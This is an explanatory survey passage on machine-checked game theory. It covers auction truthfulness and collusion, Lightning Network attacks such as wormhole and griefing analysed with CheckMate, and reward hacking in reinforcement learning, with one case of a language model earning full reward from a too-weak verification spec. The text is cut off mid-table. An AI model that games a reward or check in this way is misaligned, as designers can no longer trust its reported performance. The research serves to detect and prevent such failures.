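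Researchers also use Lean to check new results about auctions that are not truthful. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026) comes with machine-checked proofs of every lemma and theorem in its main theoretical sections.

### Rules that participants can check

Even a correct proof does not help if bidders don't believe it. Barthe and colleagues cite a study of school choice in Denver and New Orleans, where officials told parents to list schools in their true order of preference. Few parents trusted this advice, and many followed strategies based on misunderstandings of the system. In a system for assigning psychology students in Israel to graduate programmes, nearly 20% of applicants obviously misrepresented their preferences, even though they could not gain by doing so.

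Barthe and colleagues suggest giving participants the formal proof. An expert has to construct it, but a participant's computer can check it automatically. Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, instead restrict the rules to a form that a computer can check without being given a proof. In their test case, people report where they live along a road, and a rule decides where to build a facility that everyone wants nearby. If three people live at 0, 4 and 10, and the rule picks the average of the reported locations, the person at 10 can move the facility to 10 by claiming to live at 26. If the rule picks the median, nobody can bring the facility closer to their home by lying.

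The rule has to be a decision tree that compares reported locations and ends in a formula for the facility's position. For each person and each pair of endings, the checker searches for a case where the true locations lead to the first ending, but a lie by that person leads to the second and brings the facility closer to their true location. Each search is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, so the whole check takes polynomial time in the size of the tree and the number of people.

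The tree must be small for this to be practical, which limits the quality of the rule. The median minimises the total distance, but for n people, small deterministic trees can produce a total on the order of n / log n times the minimum. Small randomised trees can come as close to the minimum as the designer wants, on average.

Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) is about people who cannot follow a proof. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the point where a person might first depart from it, the worst result of continuing is at least as good as the best result of departing. Honest bidding in a sealed second-price auction fails this test. A bidder who values the item at 10 may gain nothing by bidding honestly, but could bid 8, win at a price of 0 and gain 10. The bidder has to compare the two bids for each possible rival bid to see that the honest one is better.

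An auction with a rising price passes the test. At a price of 6, a bidder who leaves gets 0, and one who stays, planning to leave at 10, can't get less. Once the price reaches 10, a bidder who stays can't get more than 0. The two auctions have essentially the same outcomes if everyone plays the dominant strategy, but in Li's laboratory experiment people played it significantly more often in the obviously strategy-proof version.

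### When two bids change together

Suppose the bidders with values of 10 and 7 agree that the second will bid only 1. The first still wins but pays 1 instead of 7, so the seller loses 6. The winner's gain rises from 3 to 9, and if the winner pays the rival 3, both bidders are 3 better off.

The rival has no reason to break the agreement, because an honest bid of 7 would lose to 10 anyway. If winners paid their own bids, the first bidder would want to bid only slightly more than 1, and the rival could outbid that and win the painting. The second-price rule therefore makes this kind of collusion more stable. A minimum price of 5 would limit the seller's loss to 2. The minimum acts like an extra fixed bid, so honest bidding remains dominant. However, the painting stays unsold if nobody values it at 5 or more.

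This is consistent with the theorem, which compares two runs that differ in only one bid. To test for collusion, a designer can let both bidders change their bids and compare the pair's combined gain. The agreement raises that gain from 3 under honest bidding to 9, so a solver would quickly find a counterexample.

A person who bids under several names also controls more than one bid. With a single item this is pointless, since an extra bid can only raise the price they pay. With several items, it can be profitable under VCG. Suppose one bidder offers 2 for a pair of items, and a second person values the pair at 1. If both are honest, the first bidder wins and pays 1. But the second person can register under two names and bid 2 for one item under each. These bids total 4 and beat the offer of 2. Each name pays 0, because the other winning bids total 2 whether or not that name takes part. The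 second person gets both items for free, although the first bidder values them more.

Caminati and colleagues use essentially the same bids in an ordinary example with three separate bidders, where the prices are correctly zero. The theorem takes the list of bidders as given, so it cannot rule out that two of them are the same person. A designer can also require resistance to false names. Mittelmann and colleagues cite Okada, Todo and Yokoo (2019), who use a logic solver to search for rules that meet this requirement in the facility problem.

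Sellers can use false names too. If the seller secretly bids 9 against the bidder with a value of 10, the price rises from 7 to 9. Honest bidding is still the best response, but the bidder gains 1 instead of 3. Xu and Cheng (2007) used SPIN to search records of real auctions for suspicious patterns, such as a bidder who pushes the price up to the seller's minimum and then drops out.

Caminati and colleagues expect formal proofs to have only a secondary effect on auction design, because the most prominent failures have come from the circumstances surrounding the auctions. In one of their examples, a seller offers two licences in turn and uses the sale price of the first as the minimum price for the second. A bidder can then pay so much for the first licence that only a monopolist could afford the second. A proof about either sale alone would not reveal this problem, because the bid in the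 first sale sets a rule of the second.

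## The Lightning payment network: proofs against attackers, colluders and profit-seekers

The Lightning Network, a payment system built on top of Bitcoin, has no central authority to enforce payment, so its rules have to protect strangers who share accounts and pass on each other's payments. Bitcoin handles only tens of transactions per second and takes about an hour to confirm one, while Visa can handle up to 47,000 per second. Lightning users make most of their payments privately and use Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, only to open accounts, close them and settle disputes.

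*Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols* (Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2021) models Lightning's rules as games to find out whether a user who follows them is safe from attackers, and whether anyone can profit by breaking them. The paper reports that the network had more than 27,000 nodes and 76,000 shared accounts, holding bitcoins worth over $170 million.

### A shared account and its penalty

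Lightning's shared accounts are called channels. Suppose Alice and Bob each deposit 5 coins at an address from which money can move only if both sign. Before the deposit goes onto the blockchain, they sign transactions that would return each person's share, because otherwise either could lock up the other's money by refusing to sign. For each later payment, they sign new transactions with the new balances and put nothing on the blockchain. Either of them can close the channel at any time by publishing the latest balance.

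Alice also keeps the old transactions, so she could cheat Bob by publishing one. If she has paid Bob 2 coins, the balances are 3 and 7, but she still holds a signed transaction that gives her 5. Lightning deters this with a penalty. Anyone who closes a channel alone has to wait before collecting their share. At every update, Alice gives Bob a secret that lets him take the whole account during this wait if she publishes the outdated balance, and Bob gives her an equivalent secret.

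To take the account, Bob has to publish his own transaction, which costs him a fee f. Rain and colleagues work through an example with f = 2. The table shows how much Bob gains or loses compared with what Alice owes him.

| Current balances (Alice, Bob) | Old balances Alice publishes | Bob claims the penalty | Bob does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 5, 5 | +1 | −2 |
| 1.8, 8.2 | 3, 7 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
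| 1, 9 | 1.8, 8.2 | −1 | −0.8 |

With balances of 3 and 7, Bob would claim the penalty and Alice would lose everything by cheating. With balances of 1 and 9, Bob loses less by doing nothing, and Alice gains 0.8 coins. In general, suppose Alice's true balance is a and she publishes one that gives her d more. If Bob claims the penalty, his net gain is a − f, where f is the fee. If he does not, he loses d. He claims it when a + d ≥ f, so the penalty deters Alice only if the balance she falsely claims is at least as large as the fee.

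In the middle row, a rational Alice would not cheat, because she would lose her 1.8 coins, but an Alice who does not care about money can still cost Bob 0.2 coins. Bob is safe from her only if her true balance covers the fee, so Rain and colleagues advise users never to let the other side's balance fall below f.

### Paying through intermediaries

Alice can also pay people with whom she has no channel. Suppose she wants to send Bob 100 coins through three intermediaries, E₁, I and E₂, who each charge 1 coin.

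1. Bob picks a secret number x and sends Alice its hash. Anyone who sees x can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can feasibly work out x from the hash.
2. Alice locks 103 coins for E₁, who can collect them by presenting x before a deadline. On the same condition, E₁ locks 102 for I, I locks 101 for E₂, and E₂ locks 100 for Bob. Each deadline is earlier than the one before it, so that everyone has time to collect after paying.
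3. Bob presents x to E₂ and collects 100. E₂ now knows x and collects 101 from I, I collects 102 from E₁, and E₁ collects 103 from Alice.

Each intermediary ends up with 1 coin. An intermediary who refuses to lock money misses the fee, and one who pays out but fails to collect loses the whole amount, so intermediaries have a reason to complete both steps.

In the wormhole attack, E₁ and E₂ work together. After paying Bob, E₂ privately sends x to E₁ instead of collecting from I, and E₁ collects 103 from Alice. The two locks on either side of I expire. E₁ and E₂ have together paid 100 and received 103, so they share 3 coins when they are entitled to 2. With a fee of f, they get 3f instead of 2f. I has had 101 coins locked until the deadline and earns nothing. Alice and Bob are unaffected, since Alice has paid the agreed 103 and Bob has received his 100.

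The wormhole attack requires no forged signatures or broken hashes. Most proofs about such protocols show that the protocol behaves like an idealised version of itself, which must allow everything participants can do, rational or not. A faithful idealised version therefore allows the wormhole too, and the proof succeeds. These proofs don't cover whether anyone profits from an allowed action, which designers had left to informal arguments.

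A griefing attack is simpler. Someone along the route, such as Bob, stops taking part after others have locked their money. The attacker gains nothing, but the others cannot use that money until the deadlines pass.

### What honest users need

Rain and colleagues represent each protocol as a tree. At every branching point, one player chooses an action, knowing all earlier actions. Every end point, or leaf, has a payoff for each player. A payoff of zero when a channel closes means the player received exactly what it was owed. The designer marks one path through the tree as the honest history, the path taken if everyone follows the protocol.

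Some payoffs include the cost of waiting, ε, or the benefit of having one's money available again, α. The model treats both as infinitesimal, meaning smaller than any sum of money, and assumes that ε is smaller than α.

A joint strategy σ that follows the honest history can have four properties. In the formulas, τ stands for any alternative behaviour and −p for everyone except p.

- Weak immunity: u_p(σ_p, τ_−p) ≥ 0 for every player p and every τ. A player who follows σ never makes a loss, whatever the others do.
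- Weaker immunity: real(u_p(σ_p, τ_−p)) ≥ 0, where "real" drops the infinitesimal part. The player may have to wait but never loses money.
- Collusion resilience: Σ_{p∈S} u_p(σ) ≥ Σ_{p∈S} u_p(τ_S, σ_−S) for every group S that excludes at least one player. No such group can raise its total payoff by deviating.
- Practicality: u_p(σ | h) ≥ u_p(τ_p, σ_−p | h) for every player p and after every history h. At no point in the game, including points that honest players never reach, can a player gain by changing only its own plan. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium.

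*CheckMate* (Brugger, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) added weaker immunity because the original property, weak immunity, proved too strict. Griefing violates weak immunity in any protocol that makes people lock money and wait for others.

Both versions protect users from Byzantine players, but they require less than t-immunity because they let a player lose an expected gain. This difference matters in the wormhole attack, where I's payoff falls from f to −ε. Weaker immunity allows this because I still has all its own money, and only collusion resilience rules out the theft of the fee.

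Collusion resilience also specifies when a coalition counts as better off, which earlier definitions disagree on. In two small games by Rain and colleagues, three players get 1 each if they are honest, but players 1 and 3 can deviate together. Doing so gives them 5 and −2 in one game, and 3 and −2 in the other.

| A deviation succeeds if | Payoffs 5 and −2 | Payoffs 3 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| any member gains | Succeeds | Succeeds |
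| every member gains | Does not succeed | Does not succeed |
| the group's total rises | Succeeds | Does not succeed |

If colluders can pay each other, only the last test gives the right answer in both games. The pair earns 2 in total by being honest, so they would deviate in the game where that earns them 5 − 2 = 3 in total, but not in the one where it earns them 3 − 2 = 1.

The wormhole attack has the same structure. For a payment of m, E₁'s payoff is m + 3f − ε, while E₂'s is −m because E₂ has paid Bob and never collected. A test that requires every member to gain would therefore miss the attack, even though E₁ can easily compensate E₂. The formal proof also includes Bob in the coalition, because he could otherwise send x to I in the model. The coalition's total rises from 2f + ρ to 3f + ρ − ε, where ρ is Bob's benefit from being paid.

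### Threats that nobody would carry out

Nash equilibrium cannot rule out the wormhole, which takes two players, or griefing, from which the attacker gains nothing. It also accepts empty threats.

Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, use a standard example. A new company decides whether to enter a market that an established company controls. With illustrative numbers, the payoffs are:

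| What happens | New company | Established company |
|---|---|---|
| The new company stays out | 0 | 10 |
| It enters, and they share the market | 5 | 5 |
| It enters, and the other starts a price war | −4 | −4 |

Suppose the established company plans a price war and the new one stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the new company would lose 4 by entering, and the plan costs the established company nothing unless the new one enters. But if the new company did enter, the established company would share the market and get 5 rather than fight and get −4. Practicality takes this into account, so staying out is not practical.

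Bob's penalty is an empty threat of this kind when the balances are 1 and 9. If Alice believed he would claim it, she would close honestly, and that would be a Nash equilibrium. But he would lose more by claiming the penalty than by letting her cheat. Rain and colleagues prove that honest closing in such cases is neither practical nor weak immune, though it is collusion resilient, which for two players is the same as being a Nash equilibrium.

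They call an honest history secure if it has weak immunity, collusion resilience and practicality. A different strategy can establish each property, as long as all three strategies follow the honest history. In the market game, staying out is weak immune because the established company can respond to entry by sharing, which avoids a loss. It is also collusion resilient because the company can instead respond with a price war, which makes entry unprofitable, but no single response establishes both properties.

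Rain and colleagues consider it unnecessarily restrictive to demand that a single strategy meet every requirement, since each kind of player already has a reason to stay on the honest path. But once someone deviates, a defender may have to choose between avoiding a loss and denying the attacker a profit.

### How CheckMate searches for a proof

The tree for closing a channel has only 221 nodes, but the players can combine their strategies in about 16 trillion ways. Brugger and colleagues therefore built CheckMate, a program that checks the properties automatically. The user supplies the tree, the honest history and any known conditions, such as a > 0. Payoffs can be formulas with variables, so one check can cover every possible balance and fee.

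Rain, Brugger and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security*, demonstrate a faster version of CheckMate on a small game. Player A goes left or right. If A goes left, the game ends. If A goes right, player B then goes left or right. In the honest history, A goes right and B goes left. The variable *a* is assumed to be positive.

| Path | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
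| A left | a − 1 | a |
| A right, B left (honest) | a − 2 | b |
| A right, B right | b | a |

CheckMate translates the question "Is the honest history weak immune?" into a formula for an SMT solver. It creates a true-or-false variable for each action, here l_A, r_A, l_B and r_B. One part of the formula requires exactly one action at each branching point, and another makes the honest actions r_A and l_B true. The last part describes the property. For weak immunity, it contains one condition for each player and each leaf: if the player's own choices allow the game to reach that leaf, the player's payoff there must be at least 0. The conditions that matter for A are

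r_A → a − 2 ≥ 0 and r_A → b ≥ 0

B's actions do not appear in them, because A has to be safe whatever B does.

The formula must hold for all permitted values of a and b, and the solver finds that it does not. It also identifies the comparisons responsible, and CheckMate uses them to split the problem into cases, first on b ≥ 0 and then on a − 2 ≥ 0. If both hold, the honest history is weak immune. If b ≥ 0 but a < 2, it is not, and CheckMate returns a counterexample in which B harms A by going left. Since going left is B's honest action, A loses even if everyone follows the rules. CheckMate then reports the weakest precondition, the mildest extra assumption that would make the property true:

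a ≥ 2 and b ≥ 0

This repairs only weak immunity. A always earns 1 more by going left than by following the honest history, so the game fails collusion resilience and practicality for all values of a and b.

Case splits can also be necessary when a property holds. Suppose B must choose between payoffs of b and −b. One is always safe, but which one depends on the sign of b, so no single strategy works for all values of b. CheckMate looks for a separate strategy for each relevant ordering of the payoffs. There are finitely many orderings, so the search always ends, and Brugger and colleagues prove that its result is always correct for the given tree.

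For collusion resilience, a counterexample shows which group profits and lists its actions. For practicality, it shows where a player would leave the honest path and the rational continuation that makes leaving worthwhile. Sometimes the weakest precondition is "false", which means no choice of values helps and the designer has to change the rules themselves.

### Which Lightning rules pass

The table combines results from Bocevska and colleagues with the fuller list in Bocevska's *Extending Game-Theoretic Security of Blockchain Protocols with Compositional Reasoning and Conditional Actions* (2025).

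| Model | Nodes | Weak immunity | Weaker immunity | Collusion resilience | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a channel together | 221 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closing a channel alone | 221 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Routing, three players | 21,688 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Routing, four players | 144,342,306 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Collecting the locked money, five players | 36,113 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
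| Auction, four players | 92 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Rain and colleagues prove that closing together, where Alice proposes the correct split and Bob signs, is secure if the balances are large enough and one unusual case is excluded. In that case, Alice could propose a split that cheats Bob by some amount, and the two could then agree on a payment of exactly that amount. The pending proposal is then fair, and Bob can sign it. Both gain the small benefit of the extra payment, so closing straight away is no longer practical.

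Closing alone puts nobody's money at risk, and it fails practicality only because Alice has to wait for her share, so she would rather close together with Bob. If the model does not allow further payments once closing has begun, closing alone is secure too. Bob then does equally well whether he signs Alice's proposal or leaves her to close alone, so she can't be sure that he will sign.

Routing fails weak immunity because of griefing. If Alice locks her money and the next player does nothing, her payoff is −ε. The three-player model must fail collusion resilience for some reason other than the wormhole attack, because that attack needs two intermediaries with a third between them and the model has only one intermediary. The model does allow many other deviations, such as sending the secret to another player or locking the wrong amount.

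The five-player model of the collecting phase fails because of the wormhole attack. The model passes practicality, so no single player can gain by deviating at any point. A designer who had checked only for equilibria, even subgame perfect ones, would have approved it. CheckMate's weakest precondition is "false", and a different fee would not help because 3f exceeds 2f for every positive f.

Fulgor, another routing protocol, changes the rules so that Alice gives each lock its own secret. Suppose she picks the numbers 5, 3, 8 and 2. The four locks, starting with her own, open with the running totals 5, 8, 16 and 18. She gives 3 to E₁, 8 to I, 2 to E₂ and the total of 18 to Bob. When Bob reveals 18, E₂ subtracts 2 and opens I's lock with 16. I subtracts 8 and opens E₁'s lock with 8, and E₁ subtracts 3 and opens Alice's with 5. If E₁ and E₂ bypass I, they know 18, 16, 2 and 3 but not I's number,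 so they cannot work out the 5 that opens Alice's lock. Rain and colleagues conclude that Fulgor prevents the wormhole but not griefing.

The auction's results depend heavily on how the model assigns payoffs. Bidders who do not get the item receive a small negative payoff, as does the auctioneer if the item stays unsold. Only one bidder can get the item, so someone always takes a loss and the auction could never be weak immune under these payoffs. It passes weaker immunity, which ignores such small losses. Its failure of collusion resilience is more informative. The auctioneer and one bidder can collude to make sure that this bidder gets the item, and the truthfulness theorem for the second-price auction does not address such collusion. The weakest precondition for security is again "false".

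### Checking a game in pieces

The original CheckMate gives the solver one formula for the whole tree, which becomes impractical for large games. Bocevska and colleagues developed CheckMate2.0, which separately checks subgames (the parts of the tree that remain after some actions) and combines the results.

A result for a subgame may not hold for the whole game. In the market game, suppose the honest history is that the new company stays out. The subgame after it enters is not weak immune, because a price war would harm the new company, but the whole game is weak immune, because an honest new company never enters. For practicality, the difference can run the other way. The subgame is practical, because sharing the market is the established company's best choice, but the whole game is not, because the new company would then get 5 by entering and only 0 by staying out.

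CheckMate2.0 therefore passes up more detailed information:

- for weak and weaker immunity, the players for whom the subgame is safe;
- for collusion resilience, the groups against which it is safe;
- for practicality, all the payoffs that rational play in the subgame can lead to.

The program checks weak immunity separately for each player p. A leaf is safe for p if p's payoff there is at least 0. At a node where another player chooses, every branch must be safe for p, because that player may do anything. At a node where p chooses, the honest branch must be safe if the node is on the honest path. If the node is off the honest path, one safe branch is enough.

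In the market game, the new company moves first, and its honest branch gives it 0, so the game is safe for it. For the established company, both of the new company's options have to be safe. If the new company stays out, the established company gets 10. If the new company enters, the established company can share the market and get 5. The game is therefore weak immune, and the possible price war does not cause the program to reject it.

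If a subgame on the honest path violates a property, however, so does the whole game, because honest players cannot avoid that subgame.

The solver now only compares payoffs, so each query is very small, but there are many more of them. For a deliberately oversized tic-tac-toe model with 549,946 nodes, CheckMate2.0 proved practicality in 37 seconds, while the earlier version did not finish in eight hours. Dividing the work does not always save time. The practicality check for closing a channel together took 2.1 seconds and 38,220 solver calls, compared with 0.3 seconds and one call before.

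The largest example is routing with four players. Its full tree of 144,342,306 nodes would not have fitted into the 200 gigabytes of disk space available, so Bocevska and colleagues generated and checked it piece by piece. They analysed each of 1,440 subgames for the collecting phase as soon as they had generated it, then kept only the result. This left a tree of 1,836 nodes, of which 1,440 stood for finished subgames. Designers who revise a protocol by changing one subgame also only have to recheck that subgame and the nodes above it.

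Even so, adding a fourth player makes the routing tree more than 6,600 times larger. The wormhole attack needs at least five players, and the five-player model covers only the collecting phase.

Open games, a separate line of research by Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, also build large games from small ones, using operators to join them. Each open game describes what players do relative to an environment. According to Bocevska and colleagues, this framework requires fixed numbers as payoffs and assumes that all players are rational. CheckMate2.0 accepts variables as payoffs and can also check whether an honest player is safe from irrational ones. It divides a complete game tree into parts, whereas open games are a language for assembling games from reusable parts.

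### What the game trees leave out

People still have to build the models or write scripts that generate them, and Brugger and colleagues describe this work as intricate and time-consuming. Leaving an action out of a model can reverse the result. In their simplified closing game, Bob can ignore Alice's proposal to close together, and the money then stays locked forever, so closing together does not even satisfy weaker immunity. In the full model, Alice can respond by closing alone, and the same honest history is secure. An earlier model by other researchers left out routing fees, so it could not show the wormhole attack. Bocevska and colleagues hope to generate models directly from a protocol's definition or source code, which would reduce such errors.

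The trees are also finite, and players take turns with full knowledge of all earlier actions. Assuming full knowledge is reasonable for closing a channel, where the important moves appear on a public blockchain. It fits the wormhole attack less well, because player I cannot see E₂ sending the secret to E₁. A defence that works in the model might depend on a player reacting to something it could not observe in reality.

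The closing model assumes that Bob's attempt to claim the penalty always succeeds. In practice, he has to notice in time that Alice has published an old balance. He can hire a third party, called a watchtower, to look out for this, but the model does not cover the incentives the watchtower would need.

The model also simplifies the cost of waiting. If going without one's money for days has a substantial cost, griefing does real damage, and people may not want to use a protocol even if it satisfies weaker immunity. Rain and colleagues note that a higher cost of waiting would also make Bob more likely to sign an unfair split, because he might lose less by signing than by waiting.

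CheckMate2.0 cannot represent events outside the players' control, such as a change in the price of a currency. Bocevska's thesis adds "conditional actions" to represent them. At each branching point, the outside conditions determine which actions are available and which one is honest. In one example, a company should stay out of a market if the expected profit is less than ten times the entry fee, and enter otherwise. The honest behaviour is then a tree with a branch for each condition, rather than a single path.

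One application is the Flare Network, which issues tokens backed by collateral. Users can return their tokens for part of the collateral only if the collateral loses too much value. Bocevska has automated the analysis and tested it on a first set of examples. The conditions don't include probabilities, so the method can establish whether users are safe after a price crash but not how likely a crash is.

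## A boat race and its score: checking rewards for exploitable gaps

In 2016 Clark and Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also get points for picking up bonus items. The bonuses keep reappearing, so driving in circles to collect them scored more than following the track. The agent learned to do this and did not finish the race.

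The agent's designers wanted a boat that races well and used the game's score as a proxy, but the agent learned to raise the score without racing, and it broke no rule in doing so. People often describe such failures with Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides these failures into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is flawed and the designer has to change it. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but the agent exploits a bug or omission in the environment, which the designer has to fix. The boat's problem was mainly the reward, which a designer can examine before training begins.

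### When a score is hackable

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and researchers call its strategy a policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected total reward. Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and lowers the true return. Suppose the boat has three policies, with these illustrative values:

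| What the boat does | True return | Score with bonuses | Score for finishing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circles for bonuses | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Finishes the race | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The score with bonuses is hackable because a boat that switches from finishing to circling gains a point while its true return falls from 3 to 2. The score for finishing only is not hackable because it never ranks any two of the three policies in the wrong order, although it is the same for circling and staying at the start.

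If the boat can randomise, however, the second score is hackable too. A boat that finishes 10% of the time and otherwise stays at the start has an average score of 0.5 and an average true return of 1.2. A boat that always circles has a score of 0 and a true return of 2. Switching from circling to the mixture therefore raises the score and lowers the true return.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens to almost every proxy. For policies that may toss a coin at the start, we can show this by placing each policy on two scales, one for the true return and one for the score, running from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. Circling is at 0.5 on the true scale and at 0 on the scale for finishing only. A mixture of the best and worst policies has the same position on both scales, so a mixture at 0.25 is truly worse than circling but scores higher. Such a mixture exists whenever a policy's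 two positions differ. An unhackable score must therefore give every policy the same position on both scales, which means it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The one exception is a constant score, which gives the agent nothing to learn from.

The general theorem also covers agents that randomise separately in each state. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that the agent can adjust its probabilities slightly in every direction. It still applies when the set is restricted to policies with nearly the highest score or to nearly deterministic ones, because both of these sets contain open sets.

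The theorem does not establish how much harm a hackable proxy can do, and the harm can be small. If finishing scores 5 and staying scores 0, the only unhackable score for circling is 2.5. At 2.4, a boat could switch from circling to finishing 49% of the time and staying the rest, which would raise its score to 2.45 but lower its true return by only 0.02. If a boat trained on the score that rewards only finishing already finishes at least 90% of the time, no switch that raises its score can lower its true return by 0.1 or more.

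### A fixed list of policies

For finite sets of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite model, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The score for finishing only was an example of such a proxy. A later formal proof in Lean showed that the theorem needs a small correction. With only two policies of different true value, a score can only rank them correctly, reverse them or treat them as equal, so no such proxy exists. The same problem arises with three policies if one of them is a mixture of the other two.

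Skalse and colleagues also consider simplifications, which are proxies that may assign equal values to policies that differ under the true reward, but never assign different values to policies that are equal under it. Not every reward has a useful simplification, partly because rewards for actions cannot produce every ranking of policies. One model with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which can be strictly ranked in 24 ways, but reward functions can produce only 12 of those rankings.

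Natural simplifications can also fail. Suppose a robot can clean any selection of three rooms, and each clean room has a true value of 1. A score that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot does not randomise. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. Scoring all three rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. It is hackable if the last value is 3, because the first two rooms together score higher than the third but are worth only 2.5.

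Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable, so designers should validate the resulting policy before using it. They also admit their definition of hackability may be too strict, because it counts every wrongly ranked pair of policies, even if no training process would move from one to the other. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score would not reward it.

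### Checking the rewards without an agent

Sheridan's *goodhart*, a free program that accompanies the paper *Catching Goodhart's Law Before Training* (2026), checks a reward design for known traps before training. The user lists each source of reward and specifies its size, whether the agent gets it at every step or only at the end, and whether the agent has to act to get it. The program also reads the maximum number of steps, the discount factor and, optionally, the training settings. It can take this information from a configuration file, an annotated Python function or, for some standard environments, the environment itself.

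One rule checks for repeatable bonuses that are worth more than the goal. For CoastRunners, the program reports an expected value of 800 for the loop and 100 for finishing. Ignoring discounting, a loop could reach 800 by giving a bonus of 8 every 10 steps for 1,000 steps. With the same timing, finishing is worth more than circling only if each bonus is below 1.

Even that may not be enough. With a bonus of 0.9, endless circling earns 90, but a boat that circles until the last moment and then finishes earns almost 190. It wins the comparison between the goal and the loop by doing both, and it still races badly. A designer who wants to reward progress can avoid this with potential-based shaping, which pays

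γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ is a number assigned to each state, such as the distance covered along the track. Without discounting, γ is 1, and a boat that returns to the same place has gained and lost equal amounts, so circling earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such payments do not change which policies are best, and Sheridan's program comes with a Lean proof of this result.

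Another rule checks for rewards that encourage an agent to die. Suppose reaching a goal adds 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts up to 500 steps. An agent that wanders for the whole episode without finding the goal loses 5, while one that dies on the first step loses only 0.01. Until the agent has learned to find the goal, dying quickly is the better policy.

The program has 44 rules. Nineteen concern rewards, 13 concern training settings, and four concern the design of the neural network. The other eight only warn about problems that the program cannot detect. Sheridan links 24 rules to Lean theorems and grades each link:

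| Connection to a proof | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| The check directly applies a theorem | 13 |
| A theorem covers the core, and the program adds discounting and thresholds | 7 |
| A theorem explains why the problem matters, but the check is a rule of thumb | 4 |
| No linked theorem | 20 |

Even the strongest link depends on an accurate description of the rewards. If the description omits the fact that the bonuses reappear, the program can't find the loop and compare it with the goal.

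Sheridan's *Reward Failure Dataset* (2026) contains 213 reward designs from 134 papers. Of these designs, 135 are documented failures and 78 worked. Each entry includes the program's warnings, so users can count both missed failures and false alarms. But 66 entries are examples built into the program, so they are a poor test of how it handles new designs. Whoever encodes an old failure may also know which details mattered, whereas a designer has to recognise them in advance.

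According to Sheridan, the program cannot find bugs in a physics simulator or detect that the designer forgot to reward something important. It also cannot detect that an agent is exploiting errors in a learned reward model or has learned the wrong goal, such as "go right" in a game where the coin was always on the right during training. Formal verification can itself become a proxy. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a language model earned full reward for programs that met a specification too weak to describe the task.

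### Why training helps at first and then hurts

Training on a hackable score can still improve the agent for a while. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates measure how often the agent takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. The possible points form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and the expected reward is a linear function on it. Training moves the point roughly in the direction that raises the score fastest.

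For the boat, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the three policies and whose other points are mixtures of them. Suppose the boat starts with equal probabilities for the three policies and trains on the score with bonuses.

| Stage | Stays | Circles | Finishes | Score | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.67 | 2.00 |
| Reaches the edge of the triangle | 0% | 55% | 45% | 5.55 | 2.45 |
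| End of training | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.00 | 2.00 |

At first the boat mainly learns to leave the start, which improves both the score and the true return. Once the probability of staying there reaches zero, the boat can raise the score only by circling more and finishing less, which lowers the true return.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards by the angle between their directions of steepest increase within the polytope. If the angle is zero, the rewards rank all policies identically. A smaller angle makes a late drop in the true return less likely. For the boat, the angle is about 39 degrees.

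To find out how common such drops are, they trained agents in small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make the proxies. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure may not apply to rewards written by people, whose mistakes are unlikely to be random.

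The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, training should stop when the score gained per unit of distance moved falls below

sin(θ) × ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's direction of steepest increase. For the boat, ‖R‖ is about 4.55, so a bound of 39 degrees gives a threshold of 2.86. The first stage gains 4.55 per unit and the second only 0.71, so training stops at the edge of the triangle, where the true return is highest. But if the designer wrongly believes that the angle is at most 8 degrees, the threshold is 0.63 and the boat goes on to learn to circle.

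With a correct bound, the rule guarantees that the true return does not drop, and no drop occurred in any of the experiments. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because training must stop as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, even though the true one might still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. It also requires estimates of how often the agent takes each action in each state, which can be hard to obtain in a large environment.

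### Choosing the option with the highest score

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, leave out the learning process and consider only what happens when someone selects options with very high scores. They write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. Optimisation means keeping only options with M > m and then raising the threshold m. They define four possible outcomes:

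| Outcome | Correlation between score and goal above the threshold | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
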